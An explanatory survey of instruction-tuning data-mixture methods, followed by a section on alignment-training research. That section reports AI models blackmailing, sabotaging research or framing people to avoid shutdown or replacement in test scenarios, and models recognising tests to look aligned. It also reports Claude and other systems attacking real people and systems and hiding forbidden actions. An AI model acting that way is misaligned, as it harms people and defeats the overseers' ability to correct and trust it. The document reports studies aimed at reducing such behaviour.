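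Choosing the task types most similar to the target worked less well. On multi-hop questions and critiques from the neuroscience papers, these mixtures scored 3 to 10 points below the map's mixtures. Similarity is symmetric and has no sign, so it can't distinguish a related type that helps from one that interferes. For critiques, this method selected multi-hop questions, the most harmful source.

### What the experiment leaves uncertain

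Models trained on the chosen mixtures scored an average of 2.4 points lower on six other task types than models trained on equal shares. Mistral scored more than four points lower with its multi-hop mixture. So a developer who wants a generally useful model can't simply adopt the best mixture for one target.

An automatic rule scores open questions by converting the model's answer and a reference answer by GPT-5-mini into embeddings and accepting the model's answer if their similarity exceeds 0.85. An answer with several sentences can pass either as a whole or when its sentences are checked one by one. This could matter because the training mixture also changes how much a model writes. On critiques, 94% of Mistral's answers had several sentences after training on equal shares, compared with 0.2% after training on the chosen mixture. When the researchers counted only single-sentence answers,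 the two largest gains held, but two others vanished or reversed.

The mixtures also differed in the number of examples per type, with about 860 in the seven-type mixture and 1,500 in a mixture of four. The extra examples of each type could explain part of the gain, but they can't easily explain all of it, because similarity-based mixtures of three types had 2,000 examples of each and still scored 3 to 10 points lower than the map's on multi-hop questions and critiques.

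The neuroscience map agreed poorly with the map for the second corpus, a set of immunotherapy abstracts. On the neuroscience papers, the effects on the three main targets had a correlation of 0.88 between the two models. Between the neuroscience and immunotherapy maps, the correlation was only 0.55 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.28 when the neuroscience map came from Mistral. The abstracts were shorter than the papers, and the second corpus had smaller pools of training examples and a tenth as many test questions, so the low agreement could reflect a real difference between the fields or just noise.

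The additive model also leaves out the order of training, which affects results. Siboni and Rostami trained a 4-billion-parameter model on definitions and critiques in two blocks, and it scored 9.6 points higher on multi-hop questions when the definitions came last. Their prediction that finishing with the more helpful source would always be better held for only one of the five pairs they had set out to test. In another pair, finishing with the less helpful source was better by 5.5 points.

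### Computing shares from loss curves

Siboni and Rostami choose which sources to include and then give them equal shares. Other methods keep every source and calculate how much of each to use. Li and colleagues do this by estimating how the loss on each source falls as its data grow:

$$L_i\approx C_i\left(N_i+k_i\,(N-N_i)^{\rho_i}\right)^{-\alpha_i}+E_i$$

$N_i$ is the number of training tokens from source $i$, and $N$ is the total. $E_i$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, while $C_i$ and $\alpha_i$ determine how quickly the loss approaches $E_i$. The term with $k_i$ and $\rho_i$ converts tokens from all other sources into an equivalent amount of data from source $i$. The method finds the shares $w_i=N_i/N$ that minimise the sum of the losses. Each source has diminishing returns, so the best mixture rarely consists of only one.

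To fit the curves, the researchers train a model on small, equal amounts of data from each source. They then retrain it with one source at a third, half, twice and three times its original size, and repeat this for every source. This takes 13 runs for instruction-following, mathematics and code data. They compare the resulting mixtures with 21 others spread over the possible shares. The resulting mixtures have a perplexity, a measure that rises with the loss, on average 0.66% above that of the best of the 21.

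The formula handles transfer poorly. It combines all other sources into one quantity, so it can't represent a case in which definitions help and critiques harm. The five runs used to fit each curve also vary only that source's own data, so the transfer term stays constant and the runs can't show how transfer changes with the amount of other data. In the fitted curve for instruction following, 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code count as only about 340 tokens of instruction data, so the method works mostly by balancing diminishing returns.

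Li and colleagues also recalculated the shares in the Tülu 3 data. The table gives average scores over six areas.

| Model | Original shares | Equal tokens | Equal examples | Computed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 50.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 61.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 64.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |

The computed shares beat the original shares on all three models, but on the two larger models, at least one kind of equal split came within 0.2 points of the computed shares or did better. IFEval scores fell from 54.5 to 48.2 on the smaller Llama and from 65.3 to 51.2 on the larger one. The method required more precise-instruction data than the collection contained, so the researchers repeated examples, and they suspect that the models overfitted to them.

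On a second collection, Orca, lower loss did not lead to better test scores. Orca's sources are older datasets that each mix many tasks, and the tests had little in common with them. A method that minimises loss is useful only to the extent that its validation data resembles the tasks that matter.

Zhang (2026), in *DomainPilot*, needs no extra training runs to fit the curves. The method records each source's loss during ordinary fine-tuning and fits

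$$L_i(t)=a_i\,t^{-\alpha_i}+E_i$$

where $t$ is the training step and $a_i$ sets the size of the initial drop. It then gives each source a score and multiplies its old share by that score:

$$q_i=\frac{E_i}{\min_j E_j}\cdot\frac{\max_j\alpha_j}{\alpha_i}\cdot\frac{L_i-E_i}{\max_j(L_j-E_j)},\qquad w_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{w_i q_i}{\sum_j w_j q_j}$$

A source gets more data if its final loss is high, if the model learns it slowly, or if its current loss $L_i$ is still far above its final loss. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Zhang increased the share of terminal-agent data by 25% and software-engineering data by 15%, and cut chat data by 8%. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 23.2 to 27.0, the score on a tool-use test rose from 54.5 to 58.1, and scores on two other tests rose by about two points each.

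The fitted curves don't support the formula very well. For four of the five sources listed, $a_i$ is below $10^{-10}$, so the curve is flat and its learning speed is meaningless. A flat curve can't explain any change in the loss, yet Zhang reports that these four fits explain 39% to 64% of the variation. The new mixture may well be better, but that isn't good evidence that the scores identify the right shares. Zhang also describes a second stage that would measure how sources affect one another, but has not tested it.

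A developer can avoid some of these calculations by tuning the data mixture for each subject separately. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that mixtures for mathematics and code kept their gains when they were tuned separately and then combined. This result fits an additive model, but it may not hold for every pair of subjects. *NebulaExp-8B* found that some code examples improved programming but made mathematics worse.

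### Changing shares during training

The best shares may change as a model learns. Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DynamixSFT*, treat the choice of source as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must work out which slot machines pay best while playing them. Every 50 steps, the method takes a trial training step on a small batch from each source, measures how much the loss on that source falls, and undoes the step. The reward for source $k$ is the average relative drop:

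$$r_k=\frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{x\in B_k}\frac{L_{\text{before}}(x)-L_{\text{after}}(x)}{L_{\text{before}}(x)}$$

$B_k$ is the batch. The researchers rescale the rewards so that the best source gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then add them to a running average $Q_k$. The next examples come from source $k$ with probability

$$p_k=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_k\,e^{\lambda Q_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\lambda Q_j}}+\frac{\gamma}{K}$$

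Here $w_k$ is the source's original share, $\lambda$ sets how strongly rewards affect the new share, and $\gamma/K$ is the minimum share for any source. Suppose two sources have original shares of 10% and 90%. If the small one always gets the highest reward and the large one the lowest, the small one's share rises to about 75% with $\lambda=4$ and $\gamma=0.3$.

Compared with sampling in proportion to dataset size, the method raised the average over ten tests from 50.0 to 52.6 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the Tülu 2 data, and from 61.6 to 63.1 on Tülu 3. A 1-billion-parameter model gained 1.0 points on Tülu 2 and 1.7 on Tülu 3. Without the original shares, $w_k$, in the formula, the smaller model scored 25.9 on Tülu 2, below the 26.7 it reached with proportional sampling. Much of the method's success therefore depends on the judgement of the people who built the mixture.

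The reward measures only how fast the model learns a source, not whether that source helps with anything else. Critiques would get a high reward if the model were learning them quickly, even while multi-hop scores fell. Shin and colleagues estimate the extra compute at 12.7% of training, but they count only one forward pass per source. A trial step also needs a backward pass and a second measurement of the loss, which would bring the extra compute closer to 50%.

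*TANDEM* (2026), which also adjusts shares step by step, matched or beat other methods on five of six groups of fine-tuning tasks.

### Dividing a budget by similarity

SMART, which Renduchintala and colleagues tested on the Flan data, sets shares before training and never looks at the model. For the main results, it selects tasks with this score:

$$f(X)=\sum_{i\in V}\sum_{j\in X}s_{ij}-0.4\sum_{i\in X}\sum_{j\in X}s_{ij}$$

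$V$ is the whole collection, $X$ the selection, and $s_{ij}$ the similarity of two tasks. The first sum favours tasks that resemble many others, and the second penalises tasks that resemble ones already selected. If task $j$ adds $g_j$ to the score when the method selects it, its share of a budget of $N$ examples is

$$n_j=N\,\frac{1+g_j+g_j^2/2}{\sum_k\left(1+g_k+g_k^2/2\right)}$$

A task with a gain of 2 therefore gets five times as many examples as one with a gain of 0.

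With SMART and 100,000 examples, Llama-2 averaged 45.0 over MMLU and BBH, compared with 43.2 using the shares that Longpre and colleagues recommended. Training on 200,000 examples from only 16 tasks gave it nearly 97% of the score it reached with all 17.6 million examples. The advantage mostly disappeared on Mistral-7B, which scored 53.8 with SMART and 54.6 with equal numbers of examples per task, again with 100,000 examples.

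SMART's similarities don't indicate which task affects the other or whether the effect is helpful or harmful, so the method would miss a harmful source, as the similarity-based mixtures did in the neuroscience experiment.

### Middle shares in five kinds of logic problem

The methods above calculate one mixture at a time. In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) instead mapped how scores change over a wide range of mixture shares. They studied mid-training, a stage of next-token training between pretraining and instruction tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B on 30 mixtures of ciphers, made-up arithmetic operations, formal logic, counterfactual questions and puzzles, with five runs per mixture.

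For all five kinds of problem, accuracy was highest on average when that kind made up 10% to 40% of the mixture, and lower with smaller or larger shares. The fitted curves peaked at 9.9% for ciphers, 15.0% for logic, 15.9% for operations, 26.0% for counterfactual questions and 35.1% for puzzles.

A larger share of one kind always means a smaller share of the others, so the experiment can't show whether too much of one kind is harmful or whether the model misses what it would have learned from the rest. The five best shares add up to 101.9%, so no mixture can include them all. The best share for each kind also depends on what makes up the rest of the mixture.

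Low shares are hard to interpret as well. Training on a mixture with no counterfactual questions lowered accuracy on them from 83.6% to 45.6%. Training on ordinary educational web pages lowered it even more, to 29.2%, so some of the loss probably comes from continued training on any unrelated data.

These choices mattered less after fine-tuning. Xu and Zheng compared a mixture with equal shares of each task type to one that was 72% ciphers and had no operations or counterfactual questions. After mid-training, the balanced model averaged 56.3 and the cipher-heavy one 36.6. After the same fine-tuning, both averaged 64.8.

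The share of each kind of problem in the fine-tuning data made little difference either. In a separate test on 24 mid-trained models, including more examples of neglected kinds of problem raised scores by 4.3 points on average, while a uniform mixture raised them by 4.2. Neither narrowed the gap between any two kinds of problem by as much as five points. Xu and Zheng note that their reweighting formula could have changed these gaps by at most about seven points, so a stronger correction might have done more.

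They also used the fitted curves to design a new mixture. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it scored 69.6, versus 66.1 for equal shares and 65.3 without mid-training. The lead over equal shares was not statistically significant. Compared with no mid-training, the new mixture raised the logic score by 17 points but lowered the cipher score by 5.

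## Teaching Claude Why: stated reasons and varied situations in alignment training

Developers also use instruction tuning to teach conduct, such as refusing harmful requests or leaving people in control, but they can't write an example for every situation a model will meet. "Teaching Claude Why", from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares several kinds of training data. Training on thousands of dilemmas resembling those in a test reduced misbehaviour on that test only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also set out ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises people on their own dilemmas, reduced it to about 1% and carried over better to other tests, though most of that effect depended on carefully rewriting the answers.

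### A test made of fictional dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this in later Claude models. The paper's main test averages results from three kinds of scenario, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

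In one blackmail scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models that choose blackmail often argue that being wiped would stop them from pursuing the goal. A well-behaved model may object but accepts the company's decision.

Most of the safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap was largely responsible for the model's misbehavior, because without training for such situations it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In a scenario about cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 committed sabotage more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

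### Good actions with and without reasons

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses to dilemmas built like those in the test. Claude wrote the dilemmas and responses, and a judge model removed every response that took the unethical option. Even so, the misbehaviour rate only fell from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the student had to learn to respond this way without them. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

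Two published responses show the difference. Without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats writes mostly about the boats and a rival system's poor record, then rejects sabotage in a single sentence. With the instructions, an AI in another scenario explains that changing its performance data would falsify records, agrees that the comparison is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels.

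These reasons are part of the visible response. The researchers turned off Claude's separate reasoning trace for all of these datasets, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of training on long traces. When Ren and colleagues used long traces to teach models mathematics, the models became more likely to answer harmful requests.

Besides changing the amount of explanation, the extra instructions specified which values the model should express. A stricter test would keep the values and actions the same and remove only the reasons.

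### Advice to people with dilemmas of their own

The next dataset is much less like the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so Claude has no shutdown to avoid and no action to take. In one conversation, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a new limit, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating only the measures that are easy to reverse.

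| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Test-like dilemmas with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the last result as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%. Either way, the advice data worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times as large.

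How the researchers wrote the advice mattered as much as its subject. They generated each answer with instructions based on Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow that part more closely. Without this rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the 22% before training. Without an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, slightly higher than with every step included.

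The test-like dilemmas with reasons had the extra instructions but not this rewriting. The comparison changes both the situation and the quality of the answers, so the 28-fold reduction can't be attributed to advice alone. Rewriting the answers to the test-like dilemmas in the same way would separate the two effects.

### Passing the test and behaving well elsewhere

A model can do well on the dilemmas by learning to recognise them. To look for broader changes, Kutasov and colleagues used an automated assessment of many other kinds of misbehaviour. The assessment is separate from the training data, but Anthropic built and ran it itself.

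Training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment, although it greatly improved results on the test itself. The model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic's released models differ in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never chose blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

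Another problem with Sonnet 4.5's score is that, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model appeared to have no misalignment because it had realised it was taking a test. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas could plausibly make a model better at recognising tests, although none of these experiments measured that ability.

Tuning a model to benchmarks can also produce broader improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. They worked on one failure at a time, trying to improve several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Having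 to improve several benchmarks may have ruled out fixes that worked on only one.

### Documents and stories about well-behaved AIs

Before chat training, Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change a model's prior about how AIs behave. They trained base models on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on stories about AIs that act in line with it. They then gave the models a short round of general chat training.

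With more than 300 million tokens of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%. A mixture with more emphasis on stories lowered it from 65% to 19%. These rates can't be compared with those for the advice data, because they cover only the blackmail scenarios and the models had a different starting point.

Many of the stories describe ordinary difficult conversations and narrate how the AI handles self-criticism or sets boundaries. None was written to resemble the test. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers suspect that the psychological themes matter, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have the same effect.

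"Teaching Claude Why" also compares two formats with nearly the same content. Each set of documents had a chat version, in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with a lightly rephrased document. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chat versions. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour than on knowledge.

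Models that gave better answers to the open-ended questions also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than the wording. But their answers differed when a question asked what "Claude" thinks rather than what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

To see whether the benefits last, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model, using tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout.

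### Tools that the model never needs

A separate experiment varied the situations used in reinforcement learning. The existing tasks covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request in the user's message, with a brief system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) or none. Kutasov and colleagues left the requests unchanged and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were not useful for any of the requests.

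Misbehaviour on the dilemma test fell faster when the training mixture included these tasks. "Teaching Claude Why" describes the reduction as substantial in its introduction, but as small though significant in its detailed results. The effect resembles what Lin and colleagues found in Sokoban, where models ignored a part of the prompt that had never changed in training. Similarly, a model that has only refused requests in plain chats may not have learned to refuse when tools are available. However, some of the new system prompts gave reasons why the harmful request might be acceptable, which made the tasks harder as well as more varied.

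### One set of cheese preferences, two values

An example of good conduct rarely shows which principle is behind it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents can supply that principle. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave, such as Claude's constitution. The method trains a pretrained model on synthetic documents about the spec, then fine-tunes it on examples of the behaviour.

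In the simplest experiment, the assistant in the fine-tuning conversations states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with those preferences might like affordable things, American things, or just those cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to a liking for American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

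The copies generalised differently. The one trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The effect was weaker in models trained on the documents and general chat data but not on the cheese conversations, so both the documents and the cheese conversations contributed.

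Bayes' rule shows why the cheese data can't settle the matter. Let $A$ be a liking for affordable things, $B$ a liking for American things, and $D$ the cheese conversations:

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Both values predict the cheese choices about equally well, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and the conversations barely change the odds. The documents change the second ratio. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the formula describes the ambiguity that the documents resolve.

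The documents describe the model's preferences as well as the reasons for them. The published *Model Spec Midtraining* dataset includes a survey of the food preferences of Llama, "the AI assistant developed by Meta", and a review of a Californian Monterey Jack with Llama as the reviewer. The experiment doesn't show whether an explanation that never mentioned Llama would work as well.

### From cheese to self-preservation

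Li, Wichers and colleagues then applied the method to scenarios like those in Anthropic's test. In these scenarios, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent its replacement. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, without tools. The table shows the share of runs with harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
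|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with chains of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5 and a smaller one for Qwen3. On both models, training on documents and then on conversations without chains of thought also beat training on conversations with chains of thought.

The test placed a familiar theme in a setting that was new to the models. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. It therefore addresses the motives that the test is designed to provoke, while Claude's constitution doesn't directly mention scenarios like the test's.

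With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same result, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. The documents helped less as the researchers added conversations with chains of thought, and with up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 did about as well without them. This makes sense if the documents mainly explain the intended behaviour, because a chain of thought can give the same explanation in the example itself. But both versions scored close to zero by then, so a harder test might still show a difference.

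### Explaining a rule or adding more rules

Li, Wichers and colleagues came closer to isolating the value of reasons in another experiment, for which they wrote three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and a third divided the rules into many detailed subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the researchers generated the same amount of training data from each of the three.

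Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions. They also made models less likely to reinterpret their safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rate fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and to zero with explanations. The specs with subrules and explanations were matched for length, so extra text can't account for the difference between them. Subrules still helped, so wider coverage of situations has some value even without reasons.

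### Other laboratories' results

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, training the model on documents about Gemini's supposed traits and then on conversations that demonstrated them. The study found that the conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports mostly negative results for documents without such conversations. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of stories, articles and textbook passages about AIs that choose good actions. They trained a second copy on similar texts about AIs that choose bad actions, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming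 and question answering.

The three models ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On a wider set of chat tests, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on bad examples did better on one test of concern for human well-being. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests that required the models to act as agents.

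One possible explanation is that documents about misconduct, whether the AI resists or gives in, make the issue more prominent and help the model learn from later training. That later training may also explain why the results differ from Anthropic's. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, while Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents worked best when examples of the desired behaviour followed them. OpenAI's documents also differed from Anthropic's in describing particular choices by fictional AIs instead of explaining a spec. The blackmail scenario was an exception to the negative results, as the model trained on good examples behaved better there, which agrees with Anthropic's findings.

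### How much moral data to include

A curator who adds lessons about conduct to a general mixture also has to decide what share of the mixture they should make up. In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) combined three collections of moral judgements into 421,662 examples. Each example gives a situation, a moral framework and a verdict, but no reasons for the verdict. Zeng and Mai mixed these examples with the Tülu 3 data in different proportions and fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

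In the value test, the model rates how strongly it agrees with a value, then chooses between an action that fits the value and one that doesn't. The score is how often the two answers match.

| Share of moral data | Consistency score (F1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8485 |
| 10% | 0.8521 |
| 40% | 0.8486 |
| 70% | 0.8378 |

The best result came with 10% moral data, but it was less than half a percentage point better than the result with none. Zeng and Mai trained only one model at each percentage and call the results preliminary, so the peak could easily be due to chance. The test also measures consistency rather than good conduct, so a model that rejected fairness and then acted unfairly would get a perfect score.

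Scores on general tasks stayed between 70.8 and 71.2 at every share, just as the safety data in Tülu 3 had little effect on other skills. The model trained on moral data alone couldn't be scored on the value test because its answers had the wrong format.

Some of the labels are unreliable. The three collections use different moral frameworks, and Zeng and Mai trained smaller models to fill in the missing judgements. One of these models, which rates situations on a five-point scale, gave the exact rating in only 54% of test cases but was within one point in 96%. Making the labels more accurate or adding reasons to the verdicts might change the best share.

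### How far the results extend

Anthropic ran its controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which its newer models had long overtaken by December 2026. Kutasov and colleagues have used their methods on every released model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but training for those models combined documents, rewritten answers, varied tasks and other changes, so it's impossible to tell from the models' better behaviour which change was responsible. The researchers also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

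Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team studies what happens inside models, and he argues that such work is needed to explain these incidents and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The incidents suggest that success on a few held-out tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in real use, though they don't contradict the May experiments, which found large differences between training sets.

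Lindsey also reports that newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Training on written reasons may teach a model to justify its actions well, but as more of its reasoning goes unwritten, those justifications become weaker evidence of why it acted.
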